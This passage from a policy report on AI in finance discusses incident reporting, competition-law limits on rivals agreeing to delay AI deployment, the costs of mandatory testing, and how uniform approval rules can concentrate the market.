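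Incident reports can reveal faults that no single firm can see, such as a small rise in a model's error rate. DORA requires firms to make a first report of a major technology incident within 24 hours of discovering it. That works for outages, but a slow increase in wrong answers may never count as a major incident. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of smaller problems from American pilots since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish those who report their own unintentional violations. A similar scheme for AI would need firms to name the model involved, or nobody could match one firm's errors with another's.

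### Agreements between rivals

Firms in the two-firm game could also avoid the race by agreeing to wait, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on when to launch a product or how good to make it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the agreement.

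A safety motive is not a sufficient defence for an agreement that breaches competition law. American engineers once had a professional rule against competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that an industry could not exempt itself by claiming that competition was dangerous. EU law allows some agreements that benefit consumers, but the firms must prove the benefit and show that the agreement restricts competition no more than necessary.

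Rival firms have more freedom to share information about faults than to agree on a delay in deployment. In 2014 the American competition authorities said that exchanging technical details of cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law, because these differ from prices and business plans. Reports of a model's errors could be similar, but a list of which firms plan to deploy an agent next month would reveal business plans. Firms can also develop an open standard for testing and leave each other free to decide when to deploy. If they want a binding delay, it is safer to ask the government to impose one.

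### What intervention can cost

Delaying a useful AI system also does harm. If an agent would prevent £2 million of fraud a year, a compulsory six-month test costs £1 million in fraud that the agent would have stopped. If the test reduces the chance of a £20 million failure from 10% to 4%, it saves £1.2 million on average, slightly more than the delay costs. If the chance was only 4% to begin with, even a perfect test would save only £800,000 on average, less than the delay costs. In its final report, the FSB also tells firms to consider the risks of not adopting AI, such as a weaker ability to detect cyberattacks, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

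Uniform rules can also create the sameness they are meant to control. If approval costs £3 million for each model, a provider with 1,000 customers has to recover £3,000 from each, while one with 30 customers has to recover £100,000. Small providers leave the market, and buyers concentrate on the approved models. A cautious manager may then choose an approved model over a better one still awaiting approval. The German switch-off rule for solar systems shows that a sensible requirement can go badly wrong when everyone follows it.

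In 2001 Jón Daníelsson and colleagues warned that proposed banking rules would lead banks to measure risk in similar ways and therefore to sell the same assets in a crisis. Supervising a supplier could also make organisations more alike, though to a lesser degree, if buyers took supervision as a sign of quality. The British rules try to prevent this by forbidding designated suppliers from presenting their status as an endorsement.

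Authorities can reduce the pressure on firms to use the same system by requiring a result and letting each firm choose how to achieve it. Since March 2025, large British banks have had to show that they can restore important services within time limits they set themselves, even after severe disruption. The rule does not prescribe a supplier or backup. But ten banks could each pass by naming the same backup provider, which might not be able to serve them all at once. A supervisor therefore has to read the plans together.
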